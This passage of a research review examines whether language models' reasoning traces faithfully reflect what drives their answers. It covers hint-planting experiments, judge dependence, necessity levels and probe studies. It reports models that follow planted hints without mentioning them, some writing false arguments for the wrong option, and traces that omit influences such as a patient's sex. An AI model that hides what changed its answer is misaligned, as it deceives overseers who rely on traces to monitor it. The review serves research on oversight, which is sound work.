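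The shuffled traces helped, although none of the traces these models wrote passed the check. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model without traces. It could still use the readable sentences after the shuffled block. It may also have done the first few steps internally, since the model without traces solved 94% of seven-operation problems.

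*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports something similar for multiplication and for dynamic programming, a method that builds up an answer from the answers to smaller problems. Removing every token that was neither a number nor a symbol from the traces hardly changed accuracy. Replacing the digits of each intermediate result with a single token that no person could read worked even better than the ordinary trace on multiplications of two five-digit numbers. It worked less well on dynamic programming problems with larger numbers. In these tasks, the model needed the intermediate results but not the sentences around them, or even digits.

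### A right answer after a wrong trace

Puduppully and colleagues looked most closely at the model that had seen only correct traces. The share of its correct answers that followed an invalid trace rose from 0.5% with 15 operations to 7.5% with 20 and 31.6% with 23. Doubling the training made little difference. At 23 operations, about half of these invalid traces were well formed and had correct sums, so a reader could find the error only by comparing the trace with the problem.

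At 23 operations, 94% of valid traces led to the correct answer but only 32% of invalid ones did. The trace and the answer were therefore still closely connected, and the 31.6% doesn't mean that the model ignored its trace. Most of the errors without a visible sign were harmless by luck. In 234 of the 377 cases in which a step used the wrong quantity, the value came out the same. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Both coincidences are more common when there are only 23 possible numbers.

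In such cases the trace may be an accurate record of a faulty calculation, as when a pupil copies the wrong number from the question, happens to get the right result, and writes down what they did. Validity and faithfulness are separate properties, and Puduppully and colleagues say they measured only validity. An overseer who assumes that correct answers come with valid traces would still be wrong about nearly a third of the correct answers to the hardest problems, despite being right about almost all of those to familiar problems.

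The same models provide a second example of how easy it is to read too much into a trace. Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, noticed that their models computed only the quantities a question required, and took this as evidence that the models planned their solutions before writing them. But the training traces had also contained only the required quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems contained no unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% with the original kind of trace.

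The original questions also always asked for the last quantity in the chain, the one that no other quantity depended on. A model that simply worked to the end of the chain would therefore appear to have selected what the question required. To test this, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. The share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems with 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% on problems with more irrelevant facts. Nearly all of the extra steps belonged to the chain for the original question. They conclude that short traces are not proof of planning. But more than 90% of the correct solutions to the new questions still had no unnecessary steps, so the models had learned more about relevance than just following the chain to its end.

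### Looking ahead in a board game

Large models are harder to test in this way because they write their traces in ordinary language. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, addressed this problem with a board game. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers had 27 language models play each other. For the 14 models whose full traces were available, they used GPT-5 to turn each of 9,696 traces into a search tree of the moves, replies and further moves that the model had written about. They checked a sample of these against trees that people had drawn up.

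A game-playing program of the classical kind uses such a tree from the bottom up. It estimates how good each final position is, then assumes that both players will choose the moves that are best for them. In this way, a danger four moves ahead can lower the value of the move the program is considering now. Chen and colleagues tested whether the language models' choices followed this pattern. They gave each position the value

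*V* = (1 − γ) × *h* + γ × (value passed up from later moves)

where *h* is a score for the position itself, based on how many rows each player has started. If γ is 1, the program relies entirely on the later moves. If γ is 0, it looks only at the position right after its own move.

The best value of γ was close to 0 for every model fitted. On turns where the short-sighted and far-sighted extremes predicted different moves, only the short-sighted one was right 1,236 times, and only the far-sighted one 512 times. Models that wrote about more alternatives for their next move tended to win more games, but looking further ahead brought no additional benefit.

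These results show a correlation between the tree and the move, which could exist even if the trace had no effect on the move. Chen and colleagues therefore deleted parts of three models' traces and had the models choose a move again.

| What the researchers deleted | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| The final statement of the decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| That, and everything about the chosen move | 32.0% to 60.2% |
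| That, and everything about the most-discussed alternative | 0.0% to 1.2% |
| That, and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 2.5% to 4.5% |

The text about the chosen move clearly affected the decision. Most of the effect came from the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, and the paragraphs where the models looked further ahead added almost nothing. In A*, by contrast, every cell on the open list can affect what the program explores next, because the program compares all their values.

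Some doubt remains about the deeper paragraphs. A model might look several moves ahead, conclude that a move is safe, and then write this conclusion in a paragraph that mentions only that move. Deleting the deeper analysis would then change little, even though it had shaped the conclusion. The scoring formula is also a simplification, and a model could use later moves in ways the formula doesn't capture. Chen and colleagues mention that it may even make sense for a model to ignore its own predictions if they become unreliable after a few moves.

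Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, give a simpler example from noughts and crosses. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models that had already learned English, and rewarded them for choosing the best move. The best of these models went from 8% to about 76% of best moves. In one game it was playing X on this board:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
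| Top | | O | X |
| Centre | X | | X |
| Bottom | O | | O |

The model played the centre square, which won at once by completing the middle row. In its trace, it named that square but gave the winning line as the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which had an empty square at one end and an O at the other. In another game, the model again played the best available move, but in its trace it recorded two Os and one empty square when the board had one O and six empty squares.

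Nagar and Tan present only a few such cases, so they don't show how common the mismatch is. Some are also weak evidence. In one, the trace misdescribes the board and the move still counts as optimal, but both legal moves lose, so either would have counted. The winning line is the clearest case because only one square wins the game and the reason the trace gives for it is false.

### From small models to large ones

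The models in the maze and arithmetic studies were tiny and began with random weights, so everything they learned about "create" and "close" came from the training logs. A large language model already has roughly the usual meanings of words when its reasoning training starts. The percentages from the small models therefore can't be applied to large ones, as Puduppully and colleagues say themselves.

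The models trained on swapped logs wrote about the wrong maze because their training required it. When a large model learns by reinforcement, its trace can change in any way that leads to more correct answers, and becoming meaningful may well be one of those ways. So the experiment shows that a trace can be useful without being meaningful, but not that the traces of reasoning models lack meaning. The GRPO result of Valmeekam and colleagues partly answers this objection, since rewarding correct solutions did not make the logs more valid. In the 2025 experiments, though, about 95% of the valid plans on familiar mazes already had valid logs, which would leave little room for improvement there.

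Some related experiments have used larger models and ordinary language. Stechly and colleagues mention one in which models trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model improved even when the traces contained wrong calculations. Puduppully and colleagues describe a study of question answering by Bhambri and others, in which correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems. The traces that produced the best models in that study were not the ones readers found easiest to interpret.

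The tasks are also narrow, and swapped traces had different effects on two of them, raising accuracy more than tenfold on mazes but lowering it slightly in arithmetic. The maze result would have been a poor guide to the arithmetic result, so it would be rash to extend either one to, say, an agent that writes software.

A limit on what people can infer from a trace does carry over. A correct answer doesn't show that the trace before it was sound, and a trace can improve the answer without being true. Both inferences failed in models that had no incentive to hide anything and, in the arithmetic study, were trained only on correct examples. The decline on harder problems is a particular concern for oversight, because people tend to check traces on problems they can solve and then rely on them for problems they can't. Researchers have to measure whether large models show the same decline. Experiments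 that plant hints in a large model's prompt test part of this by checking whether the trace mentions what changed the answer.

### Should anyone call them thoughts?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, co-wrote both the maze and the arithmetic studies. In their position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that calling intermediate tokens "thoughts" or similar words is dangerous as well as inaccurate, because it affects how people build, evaluate and trust AI systems. For example, people tend to treat a longer trace as a sign of more effort, which is inconsistent with the maze logs.

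Another example is the "aha" moment reported by the developers of DeepSeek-R1, in which their model would stop in the middle of a problem, write something like "aha" and try a new approach. A person who says this has usually just understood something. Stechly and colleagues point out that the only difference between the network's next pass and its last is that the input now includes this token. Treating the word as a sign of insight assumes that it means the same thing for the model as it did for the people whose writing the model learned from.

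Kambhampati and colleagues also find it ironic that some researchers, including Korbak and colleagues, have publicly asked AI companies to keep traces readable because, they suggest, nobody would need to ask if traces naturally revealed the model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues could accept this point, since they describe readable traces as something that exists now and could disappear. Asking companies to preserve them also doesn't require believing that the traces are complete or always true.

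Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a study in which models did almost as well after researchers cut half of the reasoning. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, warned that such text "may not be linked to the final output". The blog post *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces* largely agrees with Kambhampati and colleagues but goes further, and suggests that it may never be possible to inspect a language model's cognitive processes at all. If so, overseers who gave up on traces would not have a better way to inspect the model.

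The board-game experiment is evidence against the strongest version of the position, that the text is only decoration. When Chen and colleagues deleted what a model had written about its chosen move, the model often chose a different one. Levy and colleagues offer a way to accept both findings. They object that the criticism rules out one account of these tokens without offering another. They propose distinguishing the reasoning tokens, which are the model's memory between passes, from the reasoning text, which is what a person gets by reading the same tokens as English. The shuffled arithmetic traces worked well as tokens but made no sense as text.

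## How often do reasoning traces leave out what changed the answer?

To find out what a large model's trace leaves out, researchers can change one thing in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and look in the trace for any mention of what they changed.

### Planting a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this method in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these changed models' answers but rarely appeared in the traces. That year, Lanham and colleagues changed the trace instead of the prompt, by cutting it short, adding mistakes or rewording it. They found that the effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task.

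In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known hint experiment. They used multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. A model first answered a question without help, then again with a hint that pointed to a different option. If the model switched to that option, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the hint and relied on it. There were six kinds of hint, and a later replication by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives their wording. In the table, each hint points to option B.

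| Hint | What the model read |
|---|---|
| Opinion | a remark in which the user says they think the answer is B |
| Earlier answer | a made-up previous reply in which the model had chosen B |
| Visual pattern | ten worked examples with a black square beside the correct option, then the real question with the square beside B |
| Metadata | a block of data about the question, with B as its "answer" entry |
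| Grader | a piece of code, supposedly hidden from the model, that accepts only B |
| Unauthorised access | a notice that the model has gained access to the system and that the answer is B |

When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). Young notes that the traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

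Chen, Benton and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. They often wrote false arguments for the wrong option instead. Such a trace is more misleading than one that only omits the hint, because it gives the reader reasons to accept the wrong answer.

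Traces can also leave out influences that nobody planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models giving the same answer to opposite questions. A model might say yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", with a different argument each time. Something other than the arguments probably led it to say yes. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models in this study, but not entirely faithful.

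### How much depends on the judge?

Researchers usually use another language model to decide whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much the choice of judge matters. He collected 10,276 runs in which one of 12 open models had switched to the hinted answer, and applied three methods to the same traces. In the first, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same search, then passed any trace without a match to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer.

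The three methods classified 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the traces as faithful. The gap between the panel and Claude was much larger for some hints than for others.

| Hint | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the opinion hint, the panel accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted only two that the panel rejected. A model might write that the user favours B and then argue for B on other grounds. The phrase search counts this as a mention, but Claude has to judge from the text alone whether the opinion led to the answer, which depends on the model's computation.

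DeepSeek R1, which scored 39% in the Anthropic study, scored 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Claude. The prompts and the version of R1 also differed, so the judge can't account for the whole difference. But changing the judge alone can change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the panel and seventh with Claude.

The Redwood Research replication, which an automated system mostly carried out under human direction, had the same problem. It covered thirty models and could not reproduce the original figures for R1. R1's traces looked far more faithful than in the original study when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but the result was close to the original with the older Claude 3 Opus. The two judges disagreed on a question about an 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin. Much of R1's trace is an argument that she can decide for herself and that the doctors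 should offer insulin but let her refuse it. R1 then answered that they should ask a court to appoint a guardian, which was the option in the planted grader code. Opus 4.8 judged the trace faithful and Claude 3 Opus did not.

A model may also switch to the hinted answer without having used the hint. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the 198 hardest GPQA questions twice, without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the correct option, these 16 would have looked like cases of using the hint and not mentioning it. Chen, Benton and colleagues corrected for guessing, but they assumed that chance switches would be spread evenly over the options, whereas in practice models tend to switch to the correct one.

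To deal with this, the Redwood replication dropped every question that a model got right in any of five attempts without a hint. This raised the faithfulness scores for correct hints in almost every model. All thirty models were still more faithful when they followed a wrong hint than when they followed a correct one, but the median gap fell from 34 percentage points to 19. Young describes a larger gap in a study by Cornish and Rogers, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but less than 2% of helpful ones. The gap may arise because a model given the correct answer can often write a sound argument for it without mentioning the hint.

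According to some of Anthropic's own reports, its newer models hardly use hints, which would make these tests useless for them. In the replication, newer Claude models followed wrong hints less often than older ones, but every one of them still followed some. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints often and rarely mentioned them, but their developer releases only summaries of their traces, so it's unclear whether the hints were missing from the full traces or only from the summaries.

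Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva titled a 2026 paper *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*. Young's results support at least a weaker claim, that each of these percentages reflects the judge's standard as well as the model's behaviour. But even the most lenient method found no acknowledgement in 17% of the traces, and the strictest found none in 30%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the 12 models.

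People who read only the final answers would miss far more than people who read the traces. In a keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the answers are shorter and so leave more out.

### Influence without a name

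Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that people should not treat a trace as a sufficient explanation of a model without further checks, although they want to keep using traces for communication and monitoring. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava respond in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments confuse incompleteness with unfaithfulness, because a trace that never mentions the hint may only be incomplete.

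In the mediation experiments described earlier, traces that never named a hint still carried part of its effect on the answer. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write arguments for B, which then make it more likely to answer B. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats Turpin and colleagues' experiment as roughly holding the trace constant while the bias changes the answer, which is too simple if the bias also changes which arguments the model writes.

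Zaman and Srivastava found that the traces of three small models left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the answer switched. They then tested these traces in two other ways. First, they replaced the whole trace with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% for one model with the black squares. Second, they trained the model to forget one step of its trace and checked whether its answer without a trace changed. For the model with the 60% result, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

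Both tests show that the content of a trace affects the answer, but they don't show that the content is true. The arithmetic models in the previous section needed their traces for long problems, and many of those traces were wrong.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 traces for each question, to see whether a model would name the hint if it had more chances. Their measure is the probability that at least one of *k* traces names it. If each trace does so with probability *p*, this is approximately

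1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With the professor's hint, one model reached nearly 90% for 16 traces, while the other two stayed below 50%. With the metadata and black squares, extra traces made little difference for these models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many single traces were just incomplete. They think the flat results suggest that the measure can tell incomplete traces from unfaithful ones.

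This is weak evidence, because the formula's value rises with *k* regardless of why traces omit the hint. If one trace in ten names the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 traces does is 81%. If one in a thousand does, it is below 2%, so a flat line may only mean that *p* is very small. An overseer also normally has only one trace. Zaman and Srivastava admit that the measure alone can't rule out a model that is only occasionally faithful. Their judge also missed about two thirds of the mentions they found by hand, although their other two tests gave similar results on traces that contained none of the hint's words.

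The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete traces is still useful for anyone who wants to know what a trace is evidence of. It helps less when the trace omits the influence an overseer is looking for. If a patient's sex changes a diagnosis and the trace doesn't mention it, the overseer misses it in either case.

### Clues that take work to use

Another objection is that the standard hints are too easy. A model can take in "the answer is B" in a single pass through the network, so it doesn't need to write about it. METR therefore made hints that took more reasoning to use. One was a made-up note from a programmer that gave the answer as the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002. Another was an e-mail exchange containing a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta and an instruction to add 4 to the solution.

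The full set of 131 clues ranged from ones that stated the answer directly to complex puzzles. METR attached them to difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are much harder to guess than multiple-choice options. For each model, METR kept only the problems the model had failed in all ten attempts. It counted a clue as requiring a trace if the model could solve the clue without one at most 1% of the time.

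The results depended on which definition METR used to judge the trace. To pass the strict definition, a trace had to acknowledge that the model was using a clue, and traces often failed to do this even for complex clues. To pass the relaxed definition, a trace only had to show every major step of working out the clue. In METR's illustration, a model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, and later adds 7 to get the answer. This trace passes the relaxed definition because it contains the whole calculation, but fails the strict one because it gives a false source for the calculation.

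In 21,272 runs with clues that required a trace, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed definition. An automated monitor could also usually detect when a model had used a clue, even an easy one that the trace didn't acknowledge. METR concludes that a trace can be informative without being a full account of the model's reasoning. Other researchers had also claimed that traces can be monitored reliably when a model can't do the task without them.

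METR acknowledges that the experiment was artificial. Models often ignored the clues, so METR used a prompt that strongly pushed them to use one, which may have made them more likely to write about it. METR also expects traces to be less informative about simple influences, such as when a model reviewing a CV takes into account protected characteristics like the applicant's sex or ethnicity.

### Four levels of necessity

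Bürger and colleagues tested influences of this simple kind on tasks where the model did need its trace. They point out that a model may need a trace to reach its answer but not to take account of the factor an overseer cares about. They distinguish four levels, illustrated here with a model that diagnoses a patient and an overseer who wants to know whether the patient's age affected the diagnosis.

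| Level | What the model needs the trace for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | possibly nothing | The case is so easy that the model can diagnose it at once. |
| 1 | reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values to familiar units, but can then take account of age in a single pass. |
| 2 | processing the influence | Age slightly biases the written calculation, and could not have had the same effect separately. |
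| 3.*m* | at least *m* passes in a row devoted mainly to the influence | The model has to work out step by step what the patient's age implies. |

Every case that meets the conditions of one level also meets those of the levels above it in the table. At level 1, the trace can't be a post-hoc rationalisation of an answer the model had settled on before it began to write. Even at level 3.*m*, the model could in principle process the influence while writing about something else.

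The experiments used three difficult classification tasks. A model had to choose one of 10 thyroid conditions based on 22 facts about a patient, one of 48 diseases based on an interview, and one of 14 Olympic sports based on eight facts about an athlete. To test a fact's influence, the researchers deleted the sentence that stated it and compared how often the model answered correctly with and without it.

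### From answers to a score

Three probabilities of the correct answer are each written as *p* followed by two digits. The first digit is 1 if the prompt includes the fact, and the second is 1 if the model writes a trace.

- *p*₁₁: with the fact and with a trace
- *p*₀₁: without the fact but with a trace
- *p*₁₀: with the fact but without a trace

Suppose that *p*₁₁ is 0.60 and *p*₀₁ is 0.45. In 1,000 runs with the fact, the model gives 600 correct answers, and in 1,000 runs without it, 450. Bürger and colleagues assume that when the fact is in the prompt, the model reaches the correct answer independently of it no more often than it does when the fact is missing. At least 150 of the 600 correct answers must then have depended on the fact. As a share of the correct answers, this is

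*R* = (*p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁) / *p*₁₁ = (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60 = 0.25

Epidemiologists call this quantity the excess fraction and use it, for example, to estimate what share of disease cases among exposed people would not have occurred at the usual rate. The excess fraction is a minimum, because the fact may also have influenced some of the other 450 answers. If a model relied on a laboratory value in every run and was always right, but would have been right half the time without it, *R* would be 0.5 although the true share was 1.

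The next step is to count how many of the correct answers follow a trace that treats the fact as an influence. Bürger and colleagues use a language model for this, and it isn't enough for the trace to repeat the fact, because models often begin by listing everything in the prompt. If 30 of the 600 traces pass, the articulation rate is 0.05. The score is

min(1, articulation rate / *R*) = min(1, 0.05 / 0.25) = 0.2

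A score of 1 means that traces include the influence at least as often as the minimum requires. Here at least 150 answers depended on the fact and at most 30 of their traces included that influence, so at least 120 omitted it.

A level 1 score also requires *p*₁₀ to be below 0.01, meaning that the model almost never gives the correct answer without a trace. The researchers measured this by making the model answer immediately and reading off the probability of the correct answer. Random guessing among ten thyroid conditions would be right 10% of the time, so a probability below 1% usually means that the model would have favoured a wrong diagnosis at first and was led to the right one after it began to write.

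The researchers ignored effects of 0.08 or less, and required a larger effect in more than five cases with the same correct answer. These filters remove most chance differences and quirks of wording. The researchers also estimated the effects and the scores from separate batches of 1,000 traces. If they had used the same traces for both, facts whose effects looked large by chance would have been more likely to pass the filter, and the scores for those facts would have been too low.

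The score applies to a set of traces and can't identify which ones left something out. The hint experiments treat each switched answer as an effect of the hint, but Bürger and colleagues argue that this inference is unreliable for individual runs. A program picks tokens partly at random, and even a small, irrelevant change to the prompt can alter the rest of the trace. The answer may therefore change even if the hint's content played no part.

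### Sex, age and thyroid disease

The main results are for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. In the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a trace, and the field "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either as an influence, so both scores were close to zero. In the second medical task, the scores for sex and age were also well below 1. Bürger and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, Gemma-4-E4B and Gemma-4-31B, and report failures across the four models.

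Mistakes by the judge are unlikely to explain this. Its labels matched the researchers' own in 93% to 95% of 498 checks. For each failure, the researchers also read ten traces that the judge had marked as not stating the influence, and they agreed with the label every time.

The models might still have worked out most of the diagnosis in writing and used the patient's sex only in the last pass. To test this for one thyroid condition, the researchers took traces that a model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the point where its preferred answer stopped changing. They then added the sex to the prompt, kept the earlier trace and the stored numbers behind it the same, and made the model answer. The direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and about 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore came from changes to the trace or to the computation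 behind it, which puts these failures at level 2 or higher.

These results are compatible with METR's. METR's models had to use the clue in their calculations, so it took up part of the trace. The patient's sex could affect a diagnosis without appearing in the trace. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable at level 3.*m* if *m* is large enough, but they haven't tested this. Whether a trace would reveal a harmful influence may then depend on how much reasoning the influence requires. A slight preference for one group of patients might require very little compared with a complicated plan for sabotage.

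The study has several limits. It tested only harmless influences, and because the method needs millions of traces, the largest model had 31 billion weights. The score doesn't penalise false claims, so a model that named every fact in the prompt as an influence would score 1. Bürger and colleagues also assume that any fact with a large enough effect is a key factor that a trace ought to state, although it may only have tipped close decisions.

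They offer three possible explanations for the omissions. Normal ranges for some laboratory values may differ between men and women, so a model could use the patient's sex to interpret a value without mentioning it, as a doctor might. Sex could also slightly bias many steps without being the subject of any of them. Or the network could reason about sex internally while producing a trace about something else. The first would be innocent and the last would be a serious problem for oversight, but all three could produce the same answers and traces.

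## What do a model's internal states show about when and how it decides?

To tell an innocent omission in a trace from a worrying one, researchers have to examine the activations inside the network.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small program that predicts something from activations. Suppose that researchers want to know whether the robot's model registers that a door is shut. They run the model on many requests, some with a shut door and some with an open one, and record the vector *h* that one layer produces at the last token. The simplest kind of probe then computes

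*P*(shut) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight from the list *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a value between 0 and 1. A training program adjusts *w* and *b* until the predictions match the labels. If the probe is also right about new requests, the activations contain information correlated with the door being shut.

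The network may not use this information, though. The probe may also have learned another difference between the two groups, such as request length.

An activation intervention tests whether the network uses what the probe found. Researchers change the vector during a run and let the later layers work with the altered version. For example, if *d* is the direction in which "shut" vectors differ from "open" ones, scaled to length 1, they can compute

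*h*′ = *h* − α(*h* · *d*)*d*

With α = 1, this removes exactly the part of *h* that lies along *d*. For example, if *d* is (1, 0), then *h* = (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). If the robot then no longer opens the door, that part of *h* affected its command. With α = 3, *h* becomes (−6, 4), a strong signal in the opposite direction and perhaps a state the network never reaches by itself. A strong intervention may therefore change the output even if the direction matters little in normal use. If an intervention doesn't change the output, the direction may still matter, because the network may store the same fact in several places.

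### When does the answer settle?

Researchers can find out when a model settles on an answer without examining its internal states. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, added the marker that ends the reasoning, and made the model answer at once. On a multiple-choice question, the successive answers might be C, B, C, C, D, D, D. They treated a brief change, such as the one to B, as noise. In this example, the model settles on its answer at the first D, and any reasoning after that point counts as written after the decision.

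For Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the answer changed during the trace in 32% of queries on average. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average, which by definition did not change the answer.

| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change | Share of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 867 | 43.1% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 23.5% | 1,193 | 51.8% |
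| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 | 44.7% |
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 856 | 56.6% |

The 32% figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The answer changed on about three quarters of the mathematics problems but almost never when the model had to choose a tool. Where the answer never changed, the model would have given the same one without a reasoning trace.

Datta and colleagues also trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the current answer would be the final one. Stopping Qwen3-4B when the probe was confident enough saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. A single probe for all the tasks did about as well as a separate probe for each.

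Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only traces that made a difference. They excluded traces the model could answer correctly without, and those that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They tested three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B, on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and the GPQA science questions.

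They also forced an answer after every sentence, but recorded its probability as well. The commitment boundary is the sentence that increases this probability the most. If the probability is 0.10 before the trace and 0.12, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.92 after the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the probability usually rose in one main jump. Gemma reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

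The text before the boundary often contained a real search. In some traces, the model went through one or more confident guesses that it later gave up, and these traces were more than twice as long as the others. When gpt-oss-20b solved the same problem twice, the two traces shared most of their provisional guesses.

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has causes but no effects. To test this, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics by up to 5 in either direction and checked whether the answer stayed the same.

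| Share of numbers altered | Same answer, altered up to the boundary | Same answer, altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary clearly did more damage than errors after it. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers cut off everything after the earlier text they altered, leaving the model no later text in which to recover. Altering half of the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers, so the model was still using that part of its trace.

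After the boundary, the models often expressed doubt or rechecked their results. A check that finds no mistake doesn't change the answer, so this method can't distinguish a useful check from an empty one. Researchers could test for the difference by planting a mistake before the boundary and seeing whether the model corrects it later. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text is useless. They also note that forcing an answer is an intervention, since the model might otherwise have kept deliberating.

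### Reading the answer from the middle layers

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured from activations when nine open models committed to an answer on seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the logit lens, which takes a vector from a middle layer and applies the conversion that normally follows the last layer, giving a probability for every token as if the network had stopped there. They counted a model as internally committed to the correct answer if that answer had a probability above 0.3 at some step of the reasoning trace. They then checked whether the answer had already appeared in the trace.

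The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of simple logic problems, but only 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a test of planning a path through a graph. A version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces solved 98.3% of the ProsQA problems, although agreement was only 32.9%.

Programs sorted the disagreements into five overlapping types. The most common, with 58.0% of about 168,000 detections, was a step at which the internal signal hardly changed while the model went on writing. Li, Yang and colleagues interpret these steps as text written after the model had committed to its answer. They tested this on steps that belonged to no other type. Replacing the text of these steps barely changed accuracy, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace off at one of these steps also produced correct answers 7.8 percentage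 points more often than cutting it off at a random step.

These tests are good evidence that many of the steps don't affect the answer, but the 61.9% is harder to interpret. The method tracks the correct answer, so it can't show when a model commits to a wrong one. It also counts the answer as stated once its text appears in the trace, even if the model was only listing the options. And if the signal stays low because the lens has missed an answer already in the trace, the method might count that step as one where the signal hardly changed.

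The researchers used the intervention described above to test whether the signal affects the output. Applying it to the direction for the correct answer changed whether the model answered correctly in up to 55% of cases for one model on ProsQA. That figure comes from 20 problems and the most effective of four values of α between 1 and 10. Values above 1 reverse the signal instead of just removing it.

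| Study | What it measures | How it identifies text that doesn't affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | the answer the model gives when stopped early | the text comes after the last change of answer |
| Scalena and colleagues | the probability of that answer | the text comes after the largest jump, and altering its numbers changes the answer less often |
| Li, Yang and colleagues | the correct answer's probability in the middle layers | the signal is stable, and cutting or replacing the text does little harm |

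The studies disagree about what determines when a model settles on an answer. Scalena and colleagues found that it depended mainly on the model, while Li, Yang and colleagues found large differences between tasks but no detectable difference between the four models they compared. Both could be right, since one group measured forced answers on problems that needed a trace and the other measured a signal in the middle layers on all problems. All three studies used open models of modest size on questions with short, checkable answers, whereas an agent that works on a task for hours may have no single answer to settle on.

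These findings don't mean that a whole trace is a post-hoc rationalisation. In the problems that Scalena and colleagues kept, the model needed the text before the boundary to reach its answer. But a reader can't easily see where the boundary is, because the model keeps writing in the same searching tone after it. In the study by Li, Yang and colleagues, three language models judged the steps from the text alone and mostly agreed with each other, but they gave 82% of the steps a different label from the one based on activations.

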